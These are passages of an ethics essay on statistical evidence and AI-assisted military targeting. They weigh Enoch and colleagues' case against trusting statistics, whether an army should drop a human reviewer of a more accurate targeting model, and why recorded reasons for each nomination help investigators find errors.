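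Enoch and colleagues defend the courts' suspicion of statistics on practical grounds. If a court would convict John of gatecrashing because 98 percent of the crowd had done it, he might as well climb the fence, since buying a ticket wouldn't protect him. A target list can have the same effect. In the invented population, a young man who shares a home with a militant already has a two-in-three chance of nomination, so staying out of the group protects him very little. An average resident still has a strong reason to stay out, because joining raises the chance of nomination from 0.2 to 60 percent. But an army attacks fighters mainly to stop them from fighting, not to punish them, so incentives matter less in war than in court. Enoch and colleagues accept that their account gives no reason to distrust statistics where incentives don't.

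If an army knew that its model made fewer mistakes alone than with a reviewer, it should probably follow the parent's choice and use the model alone. Keeping the reviewer would mean accepting extra deaths so that each death had a better explanation. The army would still owe an investigation and compensation to the family of anyone it killed by mistake, and it could record the evidence about each target without delaying the strike.

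In a real war, nobody is told which army is more accurate, and the recorded reasons for each nomination are one of the main ways to find out. If a file shows that a nomination was based on a phone, an investigator who learns that the phone had changed hands can check everyone else who was nominated because of a phone. A file with only a score would show him only that the model was wrong once. Having to state the reason before approving a target also lets the officer catch the mistake before the strike.
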